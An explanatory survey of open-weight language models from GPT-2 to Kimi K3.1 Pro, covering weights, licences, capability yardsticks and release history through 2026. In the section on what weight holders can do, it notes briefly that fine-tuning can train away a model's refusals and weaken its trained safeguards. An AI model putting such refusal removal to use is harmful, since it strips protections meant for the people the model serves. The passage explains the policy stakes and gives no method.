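# Open-weight language models from GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro: which is most capable, how that is measured, and what it means for controlling dangerous capabilities

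## What open weights are and what "most capable" can mean

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is an early example. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Tencent. The strongest models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. People argue about open weights because nobody can take a published model away from the researchers, companies and governments that use it, or from someone who means harm. How much this matters depends on how capable the models are, which people measure in several ways.

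### Weights, tokens and training

A language model works on tokens, which Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026) describes as the units into which a system divides text and other content. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. To produce text, the software turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers and combines these, by multiplying and adding, with a very large set of fixed numbers called weights, or parameters. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and starts again. The program that does this arithmetic is short and fairly standard, so nearly everything that makes one model better than another is in the weights.

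The weights start as random values and are set by training, not written by a human. In pretraining, the developer's computers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training then shapes its reasoning, tool use and conduct, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

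A new release can come almost entirely from post-training an earlier model. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a news report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training its earlier Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Moonshot also replaced some of the layers that relate tokens to one another with a kind that needs less computation, but kept the parameter count the same.

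Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Adding or multiplying two numbers takes one FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, so each token uses less than 4% of the model. The total determines how much memory a computer needs, because every expert must be kept loaded in case it is needed for the next token. The active count determines how much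 arithmetic each token requires, and therefore much of the model's speed and price.

The weights are a set of files. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is a common form of compression. IT之家 considers the compressed version practically out of reach for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, and the same compression would reduce it to about 14 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card.

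### What a holder of weights can do that a customer cannot

A customer of a hosted model sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. The provider can see the request, filter it, log it, raise the price, replace the model with a newer one or close the account. It can also run out of machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. K3 was in effect a closed model at that point, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights it had promised. By 27 July the weights were out, and Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts. Most of the seven charged the same price as Moonshot.

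Someone who holds the files can run the model on their own hardware, without a provider's permission and without sending the provider any data. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes this independence as the main benefit of downloading the model, and adds that a model this large needs very powerful machines. The holder can also copy the files as often as they like and share them. If Moonshot withdrew K3.1 Pro or went bankrupt, existing copies would still work.

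Anyone who has the weights can also inspect the model, which customers of a closed service cannot do. A researcher can record every intermediate number the model computes while answering a question, or switch off parts of the network and see what changes. But nobody can yet tell what a model will do just by looking at a few billion weights.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, matters most for control. It needs far less data and computing than pretraining. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, fine-tuned an open model to make Clef, which sorts inputs into categories. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists Clef among many such offshoots of open models. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but they decide what training to accept and keep the resulting model on their own machines. Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without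 anyone else's approval, even to train away its refusals.

Developers train some safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, into the weights. They place others around the service, such as request filters and staff who ban abusive accounts. A download does not include the service's safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken the trained ones. The developer also cannot send a fix to copies it does not control.

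Many users of open-weight models pay a host to run them, because few people own the hardware for a model with trillions of parameters. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists well over a dozen hosts for K3.1 Pro. Their customers never handle the model's files, but they can switch hosts and keep using the same model.

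### Open weights and open source

Newspapers and companies often call these models "open source", as Artificial Analysis notes on the same page, but the term has a stricter meaning. In ordinary software, source code is the text that a programmer reads and edits, and someone who has it can rebuild the whole program. Weights are more like the finished program, because people can run and modify them but cannot rebuild them without knowing what went into the training.

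The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit body that has kept the definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It asks for the parameters, for the code that trained and runs the system, and for a description of the training data detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always demand the data themselves. Hardly any well-known model passes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none of them came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. (Mozilla then uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights, title included, which gives some idea of how far the strict usage has lost.)

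Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama are weights-only releases. Each developer publishes the parameters, and usually a technical paper and the code for running the model, but withholds the training data. Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, and the OSI publicly objected. Moonshot has been more careful, and Willison credits it for using "open weight" throughout its materials on K3.

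OLMo and Pythia are examples of the fuller kind of release. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with their training data, training code and snapshots taken during training. EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, released Pythia in 2023 as sixteen models of up to 12 billion parameters, with 154 snapshots of each and the means to reconstruct the exact order of the training text. Researchers can use these to find out when in training a Pythia model memorised a given passage. Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether benchmark questions were in the training data for Kimi or DeepSeek, which makes those models harder to rank.

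There are cases in between. Nvidia, the chip company, releases the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models, Brand and Lambert report.

### Licences

A model's licence is separate from how much of the recipe its developer discloses. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits nearly everything, including sale, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, calls it permissive and business-friendly. The OSI approves this licence for software, but V4.1 Flash is still weights-only. The American company Reflection released Beam 1.0 under Apache 2.0, which gives much the same freedom and explicitly grants patent rights.

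Meta's Llama licences require a company to get separate permission, which Meta may refuse, if its products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This restricts Meta's largest rivals and hardly anyone else.

Moonshot's licence terms have tightened within a year. Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, used the MIT licence with an added condition that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The K3 licence of July 2026, as quoted by Willison, requires a business that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. K3.1 Pro carries both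 conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The separate agreement affects companies that host the model in competition with Moonshot's own service, while a bank that runs it for its own staff would not need one.

Like Moonshot, the Chinese company Z.ai uses its own licence for GLM-5.3, according to the catalogue in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Brand and Lambert find that licences in general are becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary". Developers can enforce these terms only against people they can find and sue, so the terms would not stop a criminal who has a copy of K3.1 Pro.

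### Five yardsticks

People may call a model the most powerful based on its parameter count, training compute, benchmark scores, user votes or how much it is used.

Parameter counts are the easiest measure to find and the worst guide to capability. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most in Artificial Analysis's table, but the older and weaker K3 has just as many. Further down the rankings, a much smaller model can match a larger one. Artificial Analysis's companion page on models above 150 billion parameters, *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*, gives Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 a score of 318 and the company's 180-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a score of 320. The two-point difference may not be meaningful, but if size determined capability, a model thirteen times as large should have scored much higher.

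Training compute is a better measure because it rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. But it still measures only what went into the model, and a developer with better methods or cleaner data gets a more capable model from the same compute. Many developers also do not publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are the closest thing to a direct measure of ability, but each one covers little. In Moonshot's own table of results, reprinted by IT之家, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, even though it has a fifth as many parameters. Composite indices are meant to reduce the effect of any single test by combining many, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses nine.

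Developers may also have trained on the published questions, on purpose or by accident, and the usual remedy is to keep test questions secret. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on public tests such as DeepSWE, but Ergo won on a private set of tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses. Amazon considers the private set more objective because the tasks stay out of training. Amazon may be right, but it also chose the tasks, and nobody else can check them.

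User votes come from people who try models on their own problems. In the classic form, they see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Agent Arena, a newer ranking, instead uses signs from real working sessions, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first there among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models. The winner can change with the kind of task. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) puts Ergo slightly ahead of Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, on agent tasks but behind it in general chat.

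A different model leads when models are ranked by use. In the second week of November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, more than any other model, open or closed, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Price explains much of this. DeepSeek launched the model in September at $0.60 per million output tokens, or double at peak hours, while Moonshot charges $10 for K3.1 Pro. OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who runs a model on their own machines or buys directly from the developer. Download counts include some of those people, but a download does not show that anyone used the model.

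### The answer in early December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable open-weight model by most measures meant to assess ability. It leads the open models on both of Artificial Analysis's composite indices and, as of early November, in Agent Arena.

As of 22 November, K3.1 Pro has 46 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Tencent's Hy4 has 35, which puts Hy4 much nearer to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 33, than to K3.1 Pro. The page's opening sentence names K3.1 Pro and Hy4 together as the most intelligent open-weight models, but only because they are the top two. Hy4 does better in Tencent's own tests, where its results against K3.1 Pro are mixed, though The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* advises caution until third parties have run their own tests.

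The answer depends on the date. Ergo came out after that table, so its place on the Intelligence Index was not yet known. As recently as 20 October, Brand and Lambert named a different model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi, as the top open model in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

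## The release record from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 405B, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the best-known open-weight language model was GPT-2 from OpenAI, which then stopped releasing the weights of its main models. Volunteers tried to build open alternatives. From 2022 Meta released most of the leading open-weight models, and competing models came from Abu Dhabi, France and China. The table lists the largest version in each release. All are dense models, which use every parameter for every token, except Mixtral, which is a mixture of experts.

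| Model | Released | Developer | Country | Parameters | Training tokens | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb to Nov 2019 | OpenAI | US | 1.5 billion | not stated (40 GB of text) | free download, in stages |
| GPT-Neo | Mar 2021 | EleutherAI | international | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | free download, MIT licence |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | EleutherAI | international | 6 billion | 402 billion | free download, Apache 2.0 |
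| GPT-NeoX-20B | Feb 2022 | EleutherAI | international | 20 billion | about 470 billion | free download, Apache 2.0 |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | US | 175 billion | 180 billion | researchers on request, non-commercial |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience | international | 176 billion | 366 billion | free download, some uses banned |
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | Meta | US | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | researchers on request, non-commercial |
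| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Meta | US | 70 billion | 2 trillion | commercial use, with conditions |
| Falcon 180B | Sept 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | commercial use, hosting restricted |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | Mistral AI | France | 47 billion (13 active) | not published | free download, Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta | US | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | commercial use, with conditions |
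| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | Alibaba | China | 72 billion | up to 18 trillion | commercial use, with conditions |

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on text from 8 million web pages linked in well-rated posts on the discussion site Reddit. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model set records on several language tests without being trained for them. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it raised the best accuracy from 59% to 63%. The earlier records belonged to research systems, since nobody yet sold a large language model.

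OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and fake social media posts. But even on topics common in its training text, only about half of the model's samples were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

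Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, that language researchers had responded largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some suspected OpenAI of withholding it for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had chosen a staged release for its own text generator, Grover, was more sympathetic, telling MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned whether it warranted "all the fanfare".

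OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November. Outside partners got the larger versions early to study them. By August, Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as the full GPT-2, and OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of those groups had published a full-size copy, but two researchers from Brown University published one within days. Google published T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October, so the full GPT-2 was no longer the largest language model available for download when it came out.

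### What OpenAI learned about detection and misuse

OpenAI published a follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), in August and revised it in November. The report presents staged release as a way to gain time to study risks and benefits before releasing each larger model.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure does not describe the model's average output. In a later survey that scored credibility out of ten, the full model got 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI saw the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release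 the full model, because people could already download the 774-million-parameter version.

OpenAI also fine-tuned a smaller language model as a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. A detector this accurate can still be wrong about most of the text it flags. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It also found that text was harder to detect when it came from larger models or from a fine-tuned GPT-2. It published the detector while acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

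Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the models produced propaganda for each ideology, so extremists could have done the same. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This lack of observed misuse is weak evidence of safety, because someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It does suggest that the worst fears of February overstated the danger of a model this unreliable. OpenAI (2024) later said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

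### GPT-3 stays closed

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020, OpenAI offered it as a hosted service that customers' software accessed through an application programming interface (API), instead of releasing the weights (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research. Few organisations had the hardware and expertise to run such a large model. And OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, but could not adjust access to a published model that "turns out to have harmful applications". It reviewed customers' applications before they went live and cut off those it judged harmful. Only the third reason still matters in the argument over open weights, because the first applies to any business and the second weakened quickly as hardware improved and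 hosting companies appeared.

### The volunteers

In July 2020 a group of enthusiasts set up a server on the chat platform Discord to build a public copy of GPT-3. The group became EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the group assembled its own, the Pile, which has more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources.

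EleutherAI's members kept their first large models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on their hard drives for months because they considered them practice. They released the weights on 21 March 2021 and were surprised by how many people wanted them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. EleutherAI reported that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and as Curie, a mid-sized model in OpenAI's API. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 remained well ahead.

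EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022) on 96 Nvidia data-centre chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent free of charge. In return, CoreWeave asked for public thanks, a compressed version of the model and the publication of the model's weights. The paper *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes 150,000 training steps of 3.15 million tokens each, or about 470 billion tokens, but EleutherAI later gave the total as 400 billion.

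Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with FairSeq 13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four, with no clear difference on the other six. Putting five solved examples before each question raised its average score by six percentage points and FairSeq 13B's by about two. The researchers could not afford to run the five-example tests on GPT-3. In the tests without examples, GPT-NeoX-20B scored between Curie and the full GPT-3.

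Phang and colleagues claim that each EleutherAI model was, at its release, the largest public English model of the GPT type. They exclude Megatron-11B, Meta's 11-billion-parameter model, because it performed worse than much smaller models. T5 was larger than both GPT-Neo and GPT-J, but the claim doesn't cover it because it has a different design.

Black and colleagues also defended the decision to publish. They argued that people who want to keep large models private rarely propose to stop using the models themselves, and that companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them. They also argued that outsiders need the weights to study how models memorise text or go wrong. This research benefit was real, and they could cite papers that had depended on earlier releases. The comparison with companies is less convincing, because publication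 adds other users even if a company is the greater danger.

### OPT and BLOOM

In 2022 two open models reached GPT-3's size. Meta announced OPT-175B in May as a reproduction of GPT-3 and described its results as comparable. It also published the team's logbook, a record of hardware failures and restarts over about two months. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, but Meta gave the largest only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence.

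BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that the company Hugging Face organised, released BLOOM in July. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, whereas OPT's training text was mostly English. Anyone could download all 176 billion parameters. The licence allows commercial use but prohibits a list of harmful uses, which made it an early attempt to control a published model by contract.

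These were the largest open models, but they were weaker than some closed models less than half their size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists OPT, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and GLM-130B, a Chinese model from Tsinghua University, as the notable public models, and says that none could compete with Google's PaLM-62B or DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The amount of training text explains much of this gap. Meta had collected about one token of text per parameter for OPT. DeepMind used about twenty for Chinchilla, because it had found that a smaller model trained on more text performed better for the same training compute.

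### LLaMA and the leak

Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained smaller models for longer than DeepMind's rule recommends. The rule gives the cheapest way to train a model to a certain level, but people run a successful model far more often than they train it, and a smaller model costs less to run. The rule suggested about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but the team found that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

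Meta trained four LLaMA models, ranging from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It trained the two smaller ones on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available text such as web crawls, Wikipedia, computer code and books. Training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 chips.

The paper's best-known claim is that the 13-billion model outperforms GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. The published scores support this. LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests with a score for both, mostly by small margins, and does slightly better on school reading exams. But the team took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's 2020 paper, so LLaMA-13B had caught up with a closed model that was nearly three years old. By February 2023 OpenAI had improved its models and launched ChatGPT, and it released GPT-4 in March.

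The 65-billion-parameter model was closer to the leading models. It beat Chinchilla on all but one of the common-sense tests that had scores for both, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on all but two. On MMLU, an exam with questions from dozens of academic subjects, it trailed both by a few percentage points. Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because they had trained it on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the developers of Chinchilla and PaLM had used up to two terabytes of books.

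Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a February 2023 paper on release methods, describes an earlier leak, in which the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion got out twelve days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service.

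Meta could not recall the files. It continued to approve researchers and sent takedown requests to sites that helped people find the weights, but the copies kept circulating. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that runs compressed LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. Others fine-tuned the models to hold conversations. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, the developers of one of these, Vicuna-13B, reported that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality in a preliminary test judged by GPT-4. Such a judge may reward answers for sounding like ChatGPT's. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA.

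The leak showed that research-only access could not keep LLaMA's weights private, because Meta had sent the same files to many people and any one of them could make the model public. From then on LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, except that companies that followed its license could not build products on it.

### Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral

Meta removed that restriction for nearly everyone with Llama 2, which it released with Microsoft on 18 July 2023. Meta trained the largest version, which had 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. It also released versions fine-tuned for conversation, and reported that they beat other open chat models on many public benchmarks.

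Llama 2's lead on benchmarks lasted about seven weeks. In September the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which moved narrowly ahead of Llama 2 on Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The institute rated its performance between that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4. Companies could use Falcon in their products but needed separate permission to sell access to it as a hosted service. It was also expensive to run because it had two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 2, though it performed only slightly better.

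Mistral AI, a French start-up founded that spring, got stronger results from smaller models. Its first, Mistral 7B, beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every test the company reported. In December it released Mixtral 8x7B, whose layers each contain eight experts, two of which process each token. In Mistral's own tests, it matched or beat both Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, although it uses only 13 billion parameters per token. Its Apache licence made it the least restricted of the strong models.

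Independent tests give a clearer picture of how far these models were from GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested many models from 2023 and 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama 2 70B scored 25% and Mixtral 29%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35%. The typical margin of error is several points, so these scores barely separate the models. On hard science questions, the best open models of 2023 did little or no better than chance, and the closed models also scored poorly.

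### Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5

Scores rose quickly in 2024. In April, Meta released Llama 3 70B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It scored 38% on the same questions, above the older GPT-4 but below the 48% that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored a month earlier. In May, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 21 billion active parameters, which scored 42%. It at least matched Llama 3 70B, but the margin of error is too wide to say that it was better.

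On 23 July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, by far its largest model, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes it as competitive with the best closed models of the time. Epoch AI's test supports this, with Llama 3.1 405B scoring 51%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 49% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%. Neither model's difference from Llama is clearly larger than chance. This was the first time since GPT-3's release that an open-weight model could claim to rank with the leading closed models, though it came sixteen months after GPT-4.

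Meta kept a dense design. In its paper, Meta notes that Llama 3 outperforms mixtures of experts such as Mixtral, and infers that dense designs were not what limited progress. But the 405B model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token as the largest Mixtral, so its better scores do not show that the design is as efficient. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of a standard server with eight of the best chips then in wide use, so Meta also published a compressed version that fits on one server. Meta also changed the licence to let people train other models on the model's outputs, which earlier Llama licences had forbidden.

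Much smaller models soon came close to Llama 3.1 405B. A day after its release, Mistral AI published Mistral Large 2, which had 123 billion parameters and a licence for non-commercial use. It scored 49% on Epoch AI's test. In September Alibaba released Qwen2.5, a family of models with up to 72 billion parameters, trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported that the largest performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B at less than a fifth of the size. Most of the smaller Qwen2.5 models came under the Apache licence, but companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed Alibaba's permission to use the 72-billion-parameter model.

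In December the best downloadable model on GPQA Diamond was Microsoft's Phi-4, which had only 14 billion parameters. By then OpenAI had released o1, a closed model trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 20 percentage points higher.

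## The release record from DeepSeek-V3 to December 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. The strongest open-weight model has come from China ever since, although the lead has passed between several companies. The table gives the month each model's weights came out, which can be weeks after the announcement. All the models are mixtures of experts, and their active parameters are in brackets. A dash marks a missing figure.

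| Model | Released | Developer | Country | Parameters | Training tokens | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | DeepSeek | China | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | commercial use, some uses banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | China | 671 billion (37 billion active) | as V3 | free download, MIT licence |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | Meta | US | 400 billion (17 billion active) | about 22 trillion | commercial use, with conditions |
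| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | Alibaba | China | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 36 trillion | free download, Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot AI | China | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | commercial use, with conditions |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | OpenAI | US | 117 billion (5 billion active) | not published | free download, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | Mistral AI | France | 675 billion (41 billion active) | not published | free download, Apache 2.0 |
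| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Z.ai | China | 744 billion (40 billion active) | 28.5 trillion | free download, MIT licence |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 (preview) | DeepSeek | China | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | more than 32 trillion | free download, MIT licence |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | — | commercial use, with conditions |
| Qwen3.8 | Aug 2026 | Alibaba | China | 2.4 trillion (95 billion active) | — | free download |
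| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sept 2026 | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion (42 billion active) | — | free download |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sept 2026 | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion (16 billion active) | — | free download, MIT licence |
| Beam 1.0 | by Oct 2026 | Reflection | US | 501 billion (23 billion active) | — | free download, Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nov 2026 | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | — | commercial use, with conditions |
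| Hy4 | Nov 2026 | Tencent | China | 2.6 times its predecessor Hy3 | — | free download |

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3 uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but it beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 was not a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained o1.

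On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a paper describing its training. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. The competition has only 30 problems, so the two models were level.

R1's training depends on questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek first tried the method in an experiment called R1-Zero, starting from a version of V3 that had only been pretrained. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. For maths problems, a program compared the final result with the known solution, and for coding problems it ran the model's code against a set of tests. Each correct answer earned a reward, and any answer, right or wrong, could earn a further reward for laying out the reasoning and the result in the required format.

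The training software then compared the 16 answers and gave each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusted the weights to make the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, and it limited how far the model could move in one step. If all 16 answers were right, or all were wrong, every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from the question. The questions therefore had to be ones the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimisation.

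DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without giving it examples of good reasoning. Its AIME score still rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and it began to recheck its own steps. However, its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between Chinese and English.

DeepSeek fixed this in R1 with a longer training process. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then ran the same reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned V3 again on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and harmlessness. No program can check these, so DeepSeek used models trained to predict which answers people prefer.

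The published method was as important as the weights, because other developers could apply it to their own models, and within weeks small groups had reproduced parts of it. How much the method adds to a model is less clear. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University later tested models trained in similar ways and found that the original model, given very many attempts, solved at least as many problems as the trained one. This suggests that the training mostly taught those models to solve reliably what they could already solve occasionally, which is still valuable to a user who wants one correct answer.

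### Llama 4, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss

Meta had defended dense designs in 2024 but switched to mixtures of experts for Llama 4, which it released on 5 April 2025. Maverick, the larger of the two published models, did not regain the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) names DeepSeek's March update of V3 as the highest-scoring open model at that time. Meta did place high in a ranking by user votes, but with a different version from the one people could download. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion parameters, but never published its weights.

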